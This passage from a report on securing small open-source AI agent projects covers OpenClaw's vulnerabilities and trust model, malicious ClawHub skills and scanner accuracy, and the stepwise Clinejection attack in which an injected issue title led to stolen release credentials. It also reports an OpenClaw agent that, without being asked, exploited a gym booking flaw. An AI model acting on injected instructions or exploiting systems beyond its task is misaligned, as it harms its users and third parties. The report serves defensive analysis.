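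An earlier paper from the same group, *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022), found more reported flaws in projects with higher scores. Zahan and Williams attribute this to its small sample of 2,422 packages and incomplete data. Another possible reason, suggested by OpenSSL's experience, is that well-run projects attract more scrutiny and publish more of the flaws they find.

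The evidence for paid maintenance is weaker. The Atlantic Council's *O$$ security* compared funded and unfunded projects among the 1,000 most popular packages on each of PyPI and npm. Python projects funded through Tidelift, the fundraising site Open Collective or GitHub sponsorship of the whole project scored about a point or more higher on Scorecard. On npm, only Open Collective funding and whole-project GitHub sponsorship were associated with higher overall scores. Sponsoring individual developers through GitHub appeared to make little or no difference.

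The study measured practices, not flaws, at a single point in time, and well-run projects may be better at attracting money. The researchers acknowledge this, but point to 26 projects that Tidelift paid to improve specific Scorecard checks. Those projects' scores rose steadily over 20 months, while other projects' scores stayed flat or fell. This is some evidence that funding improves practices, although the group was small and Tidelift chose it. More than half of the maintainers in the group said they were unlikely to continue the work without the payments, or were neutral about it.

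Paying for a specific job has more visible results. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which arranges audits, published 24 of them in 2025. By OSTIF's own count, they found 231 issues with security impact, and maintainers fixed over 98% of them. Nobody knows how many of those flaws an attacker would have used, or how many the maintainers would have found anyway. Still, a donor with a few thousand dollars for an agent project would probably do better to buy an audit of the project's sandbox than to give its owner a small monthly donation.

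### Public money

Companies tend to fund what they use themselves, and can stop whenever their priorities change. Germany has tried public funding through its Sovereign Tech Fund, which started in 2022 and became the Sovereign Tech Agency in 2024, by which time it had committed more than €20 million to about 60 projects. It pays for maintenance that rarely interests corporate sponsors. It has also started a fellowship for maintainers, which suits people who look after several small components better than a grant to one project.

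Supporters want an EU version, with at least €350 million over seven years. The Open Source Initiative's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) backs the idea, and Linux Foundation Europe (2026) described a discussion of it at the European Parliament early in 2026. A larger public fund could support more obscure projects, but choosing them would be just as hard. The Atlantic Council's researchers point out that if a government invites applications, the projects most in need may lack the time to apply. Ranking projects by downloads reveals little about how much damage a failure would do.

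*A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024) cites evidence from the Rust programming language that paid developers contribute more often than volunteers and build more features. More features do not necessarily improve security, so a public funder would need to specify the maintenance it wants.

### A foundation for agents

In December 2025 the Linux Foundation formed the Agentic AI Foundation, with backing from Anthropic, OpenAI, the payments company Block and others. The three companies contributed its first projects: MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools; goose, an open-source agent from Block; and AGENTS.md, a file format for giving coding agents instructions about a project.

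A project that joins such a foundation gets a neutral owner for its name and published rules about who makes decisions. That would help if a solo developer fell ill, lost interest or joined a competitor. It can also make it easier for rival companies to work on the same code. But the foundation's founders presented it as a home for shared standards, not as a source of grants or security staff for any developer who asks. A hobbyist would first have to build something the foundation's members wanted to adopt, then give up some control over it.

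Its standards might help developers who never join. MCP includes a way for an online service to give an agent an expiring token with limited permissions, such as reading a calendar, so the user doesn't have to share a password. This helps limit what the agent can reach, which the OpenSSF tools barely address. It works only if the service offers narrow permissions and the developer requests only those the agent needs.

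### When a project becomes popular overnight

Critics argue that these funds choose software everyone already knows is critical, so they are slow to support an agent that suddenly becomes popular. Kamp made a similar complaint in 2014, when he wrote that "IT security is a game you can win only by losing first".

Alpha-Omega's application rules support the critics' view. It accepts applications in the first month of each quarter, works on the proposal with the applicant in the second, and pays in the third. If an agent becomes popular on 1 February, its developer can't apply until April and won't be paid until June, when the agent might have hundreds of thousands of users or none.

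The developer must also explain why the code is critical infrastructure for other software. An email agent probably isn't, even if a million people have given it their passwords, because few other programs depend on it. OpenSSF's criticality score has a similar bias, since it weights a project's age and how often other projects mention it. These measures suit a library like OpenSSL, but counting users and the accounts they have connected would make more sense for an agent.

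Funders have to be selective, since no fund could audit every agent that briefly becomes popular. Some have also tried to support projects earlier. GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund pays maintainers directly and trains them. Its first two sessions took in 125 maintainers from 71 projects that GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale* calls "important and fast growing". They fixed more than 1,100 flaws that GitHub's scanner had detected, by the company's own count, and 63% of projects gained a better understanding of AI and MCP security. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) describes work with 67 projects that matter to AI. A fund that selects projects for fast growth can respond sooner than one that selects for critical infrastructure, but only after a project has started to grow quickly.

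Much of the shared money pays for tools and services that developers can use without applying. A developer can publish an agent on npm and use trusted publishing from its first release. When researchers identify a malicious package on a major registry, OpenSSF's shared database lets ordinary scanners recognise the package, whoever wrote it. But Robinson told Techzine that maintainers on smaller code-hosting sites lack the scanning available on the big ones. The registries also need money. In a statement that OpenSSF published, they and their supporters call on the companies that depend on the registries to help fund them.

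So the help that arrives on the first day mainly protects the release, while help with the agent's permissions and behaviour has to wait until someone has time to examine that particular agent. Embedded engineers could shorten the wait, because they already respond to urgent problems as part of their job. But Alpha-Omega sends them to the critical projects within each community. Reserving a few of their weeks for packages whose downloads have suddenly jumped would take little time away from that work, and the registries already publish the download counts.

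## OpenClaw: a one-person project under mass use

Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project on his Mac in Vienna. It became popular quickly around the start of February 2026, much like the hypothetical agent that no grant could reach in time. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can run commands, edit files and send messages in the user's name.

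### From a weekend project to a foundation

OpenClaw was previously called WhatsApp Relay, Clawdbot and Moltbot, according to *Agents Unleashed*. At the end of January, Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) reported that it had more than 85,000 GitHub stars, gained in about a week. Two weeks later it had 200,000 stars and 3,400 proposed changes awaiting review, according to Fort's *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*. By 26 August it had about 388,000 stars, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026).

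Stars measure interest better than use. The project measures use by the number of new agents created, which it puts at 4.5 million a week, but one person can create several and abandon most of them.

In mid-February Steinberger took a job at OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation as an open source project" (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). The project moved to the new OpenClaw Foundation, a US non-profit, in July. OpenClaw announced an initial staff of six engineers and four people for partnerships, finance, community and hiring. The University of Michigan is the foundation's largest donor, and OpenAI is also a major donor.

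Much of the help comes as labour or equipment. Tencent, the Chinese technology company, added full-time maintainers. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, has a team working on OpenClaw that includes a core maintainer. NVIDIA contributed engineering time, and Blacksmith supplies the computers used to test each change.

Steinberger still makes the final decisions, especially the technical ones. This leaves the foundation heavily dependent on OpenAI, which employs him, donates money, pays for the project's use of AI models and supplies one of its security scanners. OpenAI has committed to keeping OpenClaw independent. If that changed, the MIT licence would let anyone continue the project from a copy, but without Steinberger or OpenAI's scanner.

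OpenClaw has ten employees, so it no longer counts as a small independent developer in this report. It was one, or close to it, when its first serious flaws became known.

### A link that gave away the agent

OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, connects the chat apps, the model and the tools. A token, in effect a long password, protects the gateway. Users manage it through a browser page that stores the token.

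In January 2026 researchers found that OpenClaw's control page accepted the gateway's address from the link that opened it. An attacker could send someone a link that opened the victim's control page but gave the attacker's server as the gateway. A single click on the link made the page connect to that server immediately and send it the token. With the token, the attacker could connect to the victim's real gateway, change its sandbox and tool settings, and run commands on the victim's computer.

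The flaw is CVE-2026-25253, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) describes how the security firm's AI system found it while auditing the code, and how a researcher then combined it with a second flaw to take over the computer. According to GitLab's entry for the flaw, users were vulnerable even if their gateway refused all connections from outside their own computer, because the victim's own browser made the connection.

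Steinberger released a fixed version on 30 January, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026). He published the advisory on 31 January, and depthfirst published its account on 1 February. Users therefore had only about a day to update before the advisory described the attack publicly. The repair time is unclear because these dates do not show when Steinberger first learned of the flaw. Every earlier version was vulnerable, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-25253*, and depthfirst reported that over 100,000 developers relied on OpenClaw.

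Trusting an address in a link is an old web programming mistake that has little to do with AI, and a web security reviewer would have had a good chance of catching it. A lone developer can avoid some such mistakes by paying for a short review before the first public release, although few would do that for a weekend project.

### Four flaws in a chain

The flaws OpenClaw patched on 23 April are more worrying in one respect, because two of them let an attacker escape a sandbox. *Claw Chain* (2026), published on 15 May by Cyera, the security company that found the flaws, describes how an attacker could combine all four. The attacker could start with a prompt injection or a malicious add-on, then steal data, gain higher privileges and leave a backdoor.

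The two sandbox flaws were in the part of OpenClaw that works with OpenShell, a secure environment from NVIDIA. OpenClaw checked that a file was inside the permitted folder and then opened it. Between those steps, an attacker could redirect the path to a file elsewhere. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. One flaw let an attacker read files outside the permitted folder, and the other let an attacker write them. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Flaws* (2026) lists two severity scores for the writing flaw, 9.6 (critical) and 6.3 (medium).

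Users had 22 days to update between the patch and Cyera's publication, far longer than in January. The dates do not show how long the repair took.

Cyera also reported how many OpenClaw servers were reachable from the public internet in May. It used Shodan and ZoomEye, two search engines that contact internet addresses and record the responses. Shodan showed about 65,000 servers and ZoomEye about 180,000. ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft* treats these numbers as a range, which is safer than adding them because the two services probably found many of the same machines. The nearly threefold gap still suggests that the services recognise OpenClaw differently or keep old records for different lengths of time.

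Neither figure is a count of vulnerable installations. Some of the servers that answered had presumably installed the April patch. Others that scanners could not see may have been vulnerable, because the attack can begin with an email or add-on that the agent takes in by itself. Counting installed versions would be more informative, but software on people's own computers reports its version only if the developer builds that in, and users who want a private assistant might object.

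The scans are better evidence of how people run OpenClaw. Its documentation describes the gateway as local-first and advises against exposing it directly online, yet tens of thousands of people or companies had made theirs reachable from the internet.

### Twelve reports a day

The maintainers received reports of both sets of flaws among hundreds of others. Steinberger wrote on OpenClaw's blog that GitHub showed 1,309 security advisories for the project from 10 January to 30 April 2026. The maintainers had published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid, which leaves 28 undecided. That is an average of almost 12 reports a day over 111 days.

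How many people this takes depends on the time each report needs. The table assumes a 40-hour week and no holidays.

| Average time per report | Total hours | Full-time people needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 655 | 1.0 |
| 1 hour | 1,309 | 2.1 |
| 2 hours | 2,618 | 4.1 |
| 8 hours | 10,472 | 16.5 |

Robinson estimates that a rambling AI-written report takes two to eight hours to handle, which corresponds to the last two rows. Even at half an hour each, the reports would have taken all of one person's working time.

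A single average hides how much longer a real flaw takes to handle than an invalid report. If a maintainer can reject an invalid report in 30 minutes but needs eight hours to reproduce a real flaw, fix it, test the fix and publish it, the invalid reports would have taken 373 hours, or a little over half of one person's time. The 535 published flaws would have taken 4,280 hours, or the time of nearly seven people. Eight hours may be too high, since some reporters supplied fixes and the maintainers use AI to write code, but the real flaws would still account for most of the work if they took an average of one hour each. They were probably the bigger burden, although Steinberger mostly complains about the invalid reports.

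The label "critical" was a poor guide to which reports were valid. Reporters applied it to 109 reports, about one a day, and the maintainers closed 95 of them (87%) as invalid, compared with 54% of the other reports. Someone still had to open each one quickly, because the other 14 were worth publishing. OpenClaw's security programme sets a target of responding to a critical report within 24 hours and fixing the flaw within seven days, or 48 hours and 30 days for a high-severity flaw. A volunteer with a day job could not reliably meet the 24-hour target, especially while on holiday.

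These are averages, and the worst days were busier. Steinberger mentions 15 reports a day and writes that the number had fallen significantly by the end of April. Other projects were struggling too. In January, the maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, stopped paying for reported flaws after receiving many convincing reports that described no real flaws.

OpenClaw responded partly by asking more of people who report flaws. Reports go to the back of the queue unless they include steps to reproduce the flaw, evidence of its effect and advice on fixing it. This could discourage someone who has found a real problem but can't program a fix. That drawback is reasonable for a team of this size, provided that someone eventually reads those reports. An automated tool, ClawSweeper, also sorts incoming bug reports and proposed changes.

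### One trusted person per agent

The maintainers must decide what counts as a flaw before they can call a report invalid. Steinberger writes that the project needed "a triage tool, not a magical sandbox", and the tool was a written trust model. He describes OpenClaw as "built for one trusted person per agent".

The current version, OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, is slightly broader and allows use by one person or a team whose members trust each other. Anyone who can message the agent can use everything it can use. If three flatmates share an agent connected to one flatmate's email, the other two can ask it to read that email, and the project does not consider this a flaw. People who do not trust each other need separate gateways, preferably on separate computers.

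Several kinds of report follow from this as "not vulnerabilities by design". They include:

- prompt injection that does not also get past a login, a policy or a sandbox;
- attacks by one user of a shared gateway on another;
- an agent outside a sandbox reading the conversations of other agents on the same gateway, which the default settings allow;
- the default setting that lets an agent run commands on the computer without asking for approval, which the documentation calls "intentional UX".

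Many of these exclusions are fair. A report that an agent can run commands describes intended behavior, and a report that someone with the password can get in doesn't identify a flaw either. Excluding prompt injection is also defensible in principle. No one can fully prevent it, as the NCSC warns, so if every successful injection counted as a flaw in OpenClaw, there would always be more flaws to report. The documentation tells users to assume that attackers can manipulate the model, and to limit who can contact the agent and what it can reach.

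OpenClaw's "one trusted person" model also doesn't cover everything the agent does. In May, OpenClaw accepted a report of a high-severity flaw that let the agent change the gateway's saved settings. Only the owner could reach the vulnerable feature, so OpenClaw might have dismissed the report under a strict reading of "one trusted person". OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) records that OpenClaw accepted it because the AI model "is not a trusted principal". The barrier OpenClaw had promised between the AI model and the owner's settings had failed.

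The exclusions cause difficulty when combined with the default settings. Suppose a stranger's email persuades the agent to run a command that uploads the user's tax returns. If the agent escapes a sandbox to do this, OpenClaw counts it as a flaw. If the sandbox is off and no approval is required, the email causes the same loss without bypassing any protection, so OpenClaw would close the report. Fewer attacks therefore count as flaws when a user has fewer protections switched on. "Invalid" in the advisory figures means that OpenClaw had not promised to prevent the problem, so some of those 746 reports may have described real ways to lose data.

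Steinberger's reply to the *Agents of Chaos* study of February 2026 has the same weakness. He complains that the researchers disabled guardrails, gave the agents broad access to the command line and used no sandbox, then presented the results as normal use. He has a point about the disabled guardrails. But according to OpenClaw's own documentation, it runs commands without approval and without a sandbox by default.

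Users also need to know the scope of OpenClaw's protections, but its pages conflict on the most important part, the default for running commands. According to the trust model, commands have full access by default and run without prompts, while according to the security programme's page, the default is to deny, with a prompt for anything not on an approved list. A user who read only the second page would think they were much better protected than they were. The command `openclaw security audit` checks the actual settings, but users who have read that the default is safe have little reason to run it.

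Even accurate pages would reach only some users. Shea-Blymyer, an expert interviewed by Fortune (2026), credited OpenClaw with trying to keep users alert but thought most average users were unlikely to fully understand the problems. The security firm CertiK argues that the project still assumed trusted, local use after people had started using it in other ways. The 65,000 or more publicly reachable servers support that view.

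The trust model gives developers who read it an honest account of what the project does and doesn't cover, and it saves maintainers from having to argue each case again. For someone who installed an assistant because a friend recommended it, the same document mostly moves the risk from the project to them. Changing the defaults would protect these users more than rewriting the document would.

### Who checks what goes into a release

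Steinberger used to publish OpenClaw's releases alone. The project shipped 106 of them in 230 days, about one every two days. He now publishes them with a foundation employee, and an automated process runs set checks on each release before someone approves it. This is an improvement on xz because the foundation knows whom it has hired, while the second person with release rights at xz was a volunteer whom nobody had met.

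It is harder to know what goes into a release. Version 2.0, released at the end of August as 2026.8.1, contained more than 16,000 accepted changes from 933 contributors, 569 of them new to the project. Most of the work was done over about two months, so the maintainers were accepting around 300 changes a day. If a person spent five minutes reviewing each one, that would take 25 hours of work a day. A team could just about manage that, but five minutes is not long enough to find a carefully hidden backdoor.

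The maintainers rely on software for much of the checking. Three scanners look for weak code, and some maintainers use AI to review contributions that AI wrote. Automated tests, which someone used to have to run on a laptop, now run on every proposed change. These methods catch many honest mistakes. It is less certain that they would catch a patient attacker like Jia Tan, who could run the same scanners and revise the code until they found nothing.

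Some contributors were already faking their reputations. OpenClaw displayed badges showing how many of a person's changes the project had accepted, and maintainers took a high number as a sign that the person could be trusted. Vincent Koc, now the foundation's chief architect, told GitHub that people copied other contributors' changes to collect the badges. At least one company seems to have done this to publicize its product. A serious attacker would have used the same method to gain the maintainers' trust.

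The maintainers now ask contributors for test results, screenshots and records of their conversations with AI tools. This helps maintainers judge whether a contributor understands the change, but tells them little about the contributor's intentions. Koc and his colleagues have also cut the number of outside libraries in OpenClaw's core and got to know the people who maintain the rest. Cutting libraries may be the most useful of these measures for a small developer to copy, since it leaves fewer to monitor.

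### What the auditors found

OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme arranged for Trail of Bits, a security company, to audit OpenClaw, which published a summary in September 2026. The auditors used AI to look for flaws, and human specialists reviewed the results. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written digest of the project's own account, lists 24 confirmed flaws. None were critical, two were high severity, 16 were medium and six were low.

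The 24 flaws came from 27 private advisories. The maintainers published only 535 of the 1,309 reports they received from January to April. The comparison is not quite fair to other reporters, because professional auditors discard weak findings before sending them, but that filtering is much of what makes an audit useful to a tired maintainer.

Most of the errors concerned permissions. Some restrictions were lost when a request passed through several steps, so a later step could do things the requester was not allowed to do. Other errors arose because OpenClaw had more than one internal name for the same thing. A rule that blocked a tool under one name could miss it under another. In others, the program checked one resource and then acted on a different one, as in the sandbox flaws Cyera found in the spring.

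The auditors also found that an agent could keep working with access that its owner had withdrawn. An ordinary web request lasts a second or so, so checking permission at the start is usually enough, but an agent may work on one request for hours. If a company removes an employee's access at noon, a task that the employee started at 11 should stop too. Other developers can avoid this problem by checking permission again before each action, which takes little extra work if they design for it from the beginning.

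OpenClaw version 2.0 and a separate long-term version, 2026.7.33, fixed everything that needed fixing. The long-term version may matter more in the end because it lets users get security fixes without also taking thousands of other changes.

The audit found no critical flaws, which is encouraging for a program that had 14 published critical advisories by the end of April. Some may remain, since any audit covers a limited amount of code for a limited time, and OpenClaw changes hundreds of times a day. The results also apply less to a person who runs OpenClaw alone with approvals and the sandbox off, because that person has switched off several of the barriers the auditors were testing. Steinberger writes that most of the hardening work "targets multi-user threats most users never hit".

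### A sandbox that stays off

OpenClaw did not change the defaults in version 2.0, though the release was an obvious chance to do so. In an otherwise fairly positive account of the release's security, TechSpot observed that sandboxing "remains off by default". The new version does hide passwords and keys from the chat history and the model when a user enters them. It also lets users see where an add-on came from before installing it, and one-time approvals now expire if the automated task they covered changes.

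OpenClaw 2.0 also makes installation safer by stopping any installation that would put an unprotected gateway on a network, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*. The release lets several people work in one live session with different levels of access, but its documentation warns that these levels are not a security boundary. A company could easily make the mistake of relying on "read-only" access for protection against a hostile colleague.

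The new password handling works much better with a sandbox. Keeping a key out of the conversation stops the model from repeating it, but an agent running outside a sandbox may still be able to open the file that stores the key.

Steinberger leaves the sandbox off by default to keep OpenClaw convenient. He told GitHub that balancing convenience against safety is "a hard game", and the maintainers got complaints when they restricted the agent to one folder. Many people want an assistant that can find any document on their laptop, and a container would get in the way. Installing container software is also an obstacle for the non-programmers in OpenClaw's audience. Pirch and colleagues found that Nanobot's sandbox is also off by default.

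A sandbox would not have solved every problem either. In August an Australian man asked his OpenClaw agent to book a morning gym class. TechSpot reports that the agent found a flaw in the booking software and, without being told to, used it to get him ahead of the queue. Booking the class required access to the gym's website, so a sandbox that allowed the task would also have allowed the exploit. The flaw was in the gym's software and nobody had attacked OpenClaw, so the incident would not belong in OpenClaw's advisory figures either.

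Still, convenience is a weaker reason than it seems for leaving the sandbox off by default. The people who would benefit most from a sandbox are the least likely to find the setting, and people who know enough to judge the risk can turn it off in a minute. OpenClaw could sandbox only the sessions that handle messages and web pages from strangers, not the owner's direct requests. That would bother fewer users than a complete sandbox. It would also make more prompt injection reports count as flaws, because there would be a barrier for the injections to get past.

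Stronger isolation is coming to companies first. Lin (2026), in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, writes that most organisations' IT departments ban agents like OpenClaw by default. The enterprise version adds firm boundaries between trusted and untrusted work and proper separation between users. It began inside OpenAI, which donated it to the foundation, and Red Hat and NVIDIA are helping to develop it. In late September the foundation considered it ready for internal trials. It is free, but it is built for corporate server clusters, so home users are not going to run it.

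### What needed outside help

Steinberger could have made several of the improvements by himself. Writing down the trust model took time and some stubbornness, but no money. The January fix was an ordinary repair to a web page. Any developer can move features out of the core and drop libraries, though it is hard to find the time when thousands of people are asking for new features. He could also turn the sandbox on without a sponsor if he were willing to put up with complaints.

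Finding the flaws took outsiders, since Steinberger could not have been expected to see the mistakes in code that he and his AI tools had just written. Outsiders found many of them within weeks. By mid-February, OpenClaw had published 73 flaws, 15 of them found by AISLE, a company that looks for flaws with an AI system. AISLE also supplied fixes, which help an overworked maintainer more than severity scores do. AISLE, depthfirst and Cyera were all advertising their products, which is a large part of why a free program got so much expert attention.

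There were also more reports than one person could handle under any plausible assumption about time. Volunteers, most of them with day jobs, did much of that work before the foundation hired anyone. Steinberger calls them "an army of maintainers". It costs money to have a second person approve releases, keep somebody on call for critical reports and run computers that test hundreds of changes a day, and the sponsors now cover at least some of that cost.

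Most of this help came because OpenClaw was famous. Microsoft and NVIDIA have built products on it, so they benefit from keeping it safe. An agent with 2,000 users would hold just as many passwords per person and could contain the same mistake in its control page, but no large company would lend it an engineer. It would also receive far fewer than twelve reports a day, possibly none, and its developer might easily conclude from this that the code was sound.

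## ClawHub and Cline: malicious add-ons and a hijacked release

Even if a developer fixes every flaw in an agent's own code, its users may still run an attacker's program. In early 2026, criminals uploaded malware disguised as useful add-ons to ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry of skills. In February, someone stole a credential for publishing Cline, an open-source coding agent, and released an unauthorized version.

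### What a skill can do without any code

A skill's name, description and instructions are in a file called SKILL.md. The author can add scripts and reference documents to the same folder. When the agent uses the skill, the harness loads the instructions into the model's input.

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that summarises a table of data. Its last step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address, supposedly to validate it. The skill can do this without any code, so a virus scanner has nothing to detect.

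The model may not refuse either. Developers can train a model to ignore commands in an email, which it only has to read, but people install a skill because they want the agent to follow it. The upload step looks like the skill's other steps, except that the user wouldn't want it. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, points out that nothing separates a skill's instructions from the agent's authority. Installing a malicious skill therefore gives its author control of every account the agent is logged in to.

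Banning skills that use sensitive abilities would remove most of the useful ones. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) searched the text of 64,324 ClawHub skills and found signs of shell commands in 58% and of network access in 57%. A skill built to steal needs little more than these two abilities, and legitimate skills, such as one that files expenses, need them too.

### The first wave

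ClawHub had no moderation at first, according to Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched*. Between 27 January and 1 February, attackers published more than 230 malicious skills on ClawHub and GitHub, and users downloaded them thousands of times. Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, then audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub with help from his own OpenClaw agent and confirmed that 341 were malicious. All but six seemed to come from one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

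The campaign's skills posed as tools such as cryptocurrency trackers and YouTube summarisers, and 29 of them had names resembling ClawHub's own. Their professional-looking documentation had a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to download a program or paste a command into the terminal. On a Mac, the command installed a password stealer that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. Windows users got a password-protected archive, which antivirus software could not inspect.

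The other six were more varied. One posed as a weather tool and sent the file containing OpenClaw's keys to an outside address. Two offered a working search of a betting market, but a line hidden deep in their code gave the attacker control of the computer.

OpenClaw's sandbox would have done little against the main campaign. When users paste a command into their own terminal, it runs outside the agent, so the agent's limits don't apply. The skills had to be caught before users saw them, and only the registry could do that for everyone.

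Simple measures could have caught many of the malicious skills. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-checking service, had analysed 314 skills from one ClawHub account, "hightower6eu", and the number was still growing. A limit on how many skills a new account can publish in a week would have been very easy to add. Attackers could open more accounts, but each one takes effort and leaves a trace. By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills out of more than 10,700, and some of the new ones posed as security scanners.

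### How many skills are malicious

Published figures run from under 1% of skills to nearly half, mostly because researchers have counted different things.

Some studies confirmed each case they counted. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) covered 98,380 skills collected in January from two registries other than ClawHub, and reported 157 as malicious. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) used software that analyses a skill's instructions and code together to check the 66,157 skills on ClawHub on 20 April. The software identified 2,473 candidates, and the researchers confirmed 627 after running candidates and reviewing the evidence by hand.

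Other studies counted warnings. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (Hu and Shang, 2026) used the labels that ClawHub displayed. Xiong and Zhang compared three scanners' results in June, and Yang and colleagues collected reports from NVIDIA's SkillSpector scanner.

| Source | Skills | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | 2,857 | Confirmed malicious | 12% |
| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 | Malicious | Just under 8% |
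| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380, not on ClawHub | Confirmed malicious | 0.16% |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* | 66,157 | Confirmed malicious | 0.95% |
| Hu and Shang | 26,502 | Suspicious or malicious label | Over 30% |
| Xiong and Zhang | 61,990 | A flag from at least one of three scanners | 39% |
| Yang and colleagues | 84,560 | SkillSpector's advice not to install | 46% |

Koi found high shares of malicious skills partly because the attackers arrived while ClawHub was small. The registry then grew quickly, reaching 65,175 skills by late June, and most of the new skills were presumably not malicious.

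The best estimate is probably that about 1% of skills were designed to do harm by the spring, although the confirmed counts are minimums. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 highly malicious skills on ClawHub, but its researchers did not have time to review everything their scanner had flagged. Human reviewers disagree too. When Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 skills from the January study, they confirmed 95 as malicious, judged 34 harmless, and found the other 28 risky or too unclear to classify.

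### Why the warnings are mostly false alarms

Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Cisco's skill-scanner, the best of those that registries use, missed 4.9% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8% of the harmless ones. Skill-vetter, a free alternative that no registry had adopted, missed 7.0% and wrongly flagged 6.3%.

When few skills are malicious, those error rates mean that most flags are false alarms. Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious. Cisco's scanner would catch 95 of the malicious skills but also flag about 1,760 harmless ones, so only one flag in 20 would be right. With skill-vetter, about one in eight would be right. These figures are rough because Yang and colleagues' test used many skills that researchers had built for the purpose, and real ones may be easier or harder to judge.

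Many of the false alarms occur because scanners flag skills that read a password, even when a skill needs one to do its job, such as logging in to check email. Some rules are triggered by single words, such as "ignore", which is common in both prompt injections and ordinary English. Scanners that use a language model make fewer of these mistakes, but they sometimes detect a malicious instruction and then rate it as minor or conclude that it is harmless.

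A flag can also be correct when the skill isn't malicious. Xiong and Zhang had two people with security experience label 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They judged whether each skill raised a definite concern that warranted human review, which is a lower standard than malice. By that standard, between 51% and 75% of each scanner's flags were correct. But the scanners found only 22% to 61% of the skills that warranted review, and the reviewers would have flagged about a quarter of those that all three scanners had passed. The sample came from just 276 skills that had not changed since March, so these rates may not hold for the whole registry.

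So a clean result is weak evidence that a skill is safe, and a warning is very weak evidence that it is malicious. Other users' opinions usually can't help either, since 78% of the listings in June had neither a star nor a comment.

### Scanning, and 460 appeals

In February OpenClaw began sending every new skill to VirusTotal. The service checks the files against known malware, and a language model then reads the whole package and describes what it does. ClawHub automatically approves skills rated benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan daily, in case a skill changes. When OpenClaw announced the scans, it admitted that harmful instructions in plain language "won't trigger a virus signature".

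ClawHub has since added SkillSpector, which looks for hidden instructions and for differences between what a skill claims to do and what it does. An AI agent called ClawScan reads the results from VirusTotal, SkillSpector and ClawHub's own code checks, considers the publisher's history and gives a verdict before the skill appears on ClawHub. Users also get a "Skill Card" that lists where the skill came from and what it can do.

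OpenClaw published the verdicts for 67,453 skills. ClawScan classified 206 as malicious and 25,504 as suspicious. Of the 206, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. ClawScan received VirusTotal's results before reaching its verdicts, so this difference does not prove that VirusTotal is the better scanner.

The 25,504 flagged skills are a bigger problem for users, because people will soon learn to click past a warning that appears on 38% of skills. According to OpenClaw, the team closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub in one month, and around 460 of them were appeals from authors whose skills the automatic check had wrongly marked as suspicious. At half an hour each, 700 issues would take two people a month of full-time work. The number of wrong warnings is probably much higher than 460, since many authors will not have noticed the label or bothered to complain.

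Most of the malicious skills seem to have disappeared. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 that *From Instructions to Exploits* had confirmed in April were still identifiable in the registry, and all 23 were labelled malicious or suspicious. All the malicious skills from the two publishers that had dominated the list were gone. It is unclear how long each skill had been available before then or how many people had installed it.

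A one-person project could not run this system. ClawScan uses a commercial OpenAI model to process thousands of new versions a day. Tencent's maintainers also work on ClawHub, and another company, Convex, helped maintain it. Instead of opening a marketplace, a small developer would do better to include a few skills they have read themselves or send users to a registry that scans its skills. Some registries don't scan. Yang and colleagues found no scanner at SkillsMP, which indexes more than four million skill files.

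### A bug report that ran commands

Cline works inside code editors and from the command line, and had passed five million installs by early 2026. Its maker is a company, not a small independent developer in this report's sense, but like any popular project, Cline had to sort its issues, the bug reports and requests that anyone can post on a project's GitHub page. On 21 December 2025, the company gave this job to an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude.

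Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found a way to get from an issue to Cline's releases, which he describes in *Clinejection*. It had four steps:

1. The agent started whenever anyone opened an issue, and the issue's title became part of the model's instructions. A stranger could therefore write instructions in the title.
2. Cline had allowed the agent to run shell commands. A title could persuade it to install a package from the attacker, whose code then ran on Cline's build system.
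3. That job had few secrets to steal, but it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published Cline's nightly test version. The attacker could replace files in the cache.
4. The nightly job loaded those files, which let the attacker's code copy the credentials for publishing.

Cline required a maintainer to approve its main releases. However, the credentials for publishing the test version also worked for the main one, and anyone who had them could skip the approval by uploading directly to the registry.

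### Five weeks of unanswered messages

Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private channel and by email. He tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

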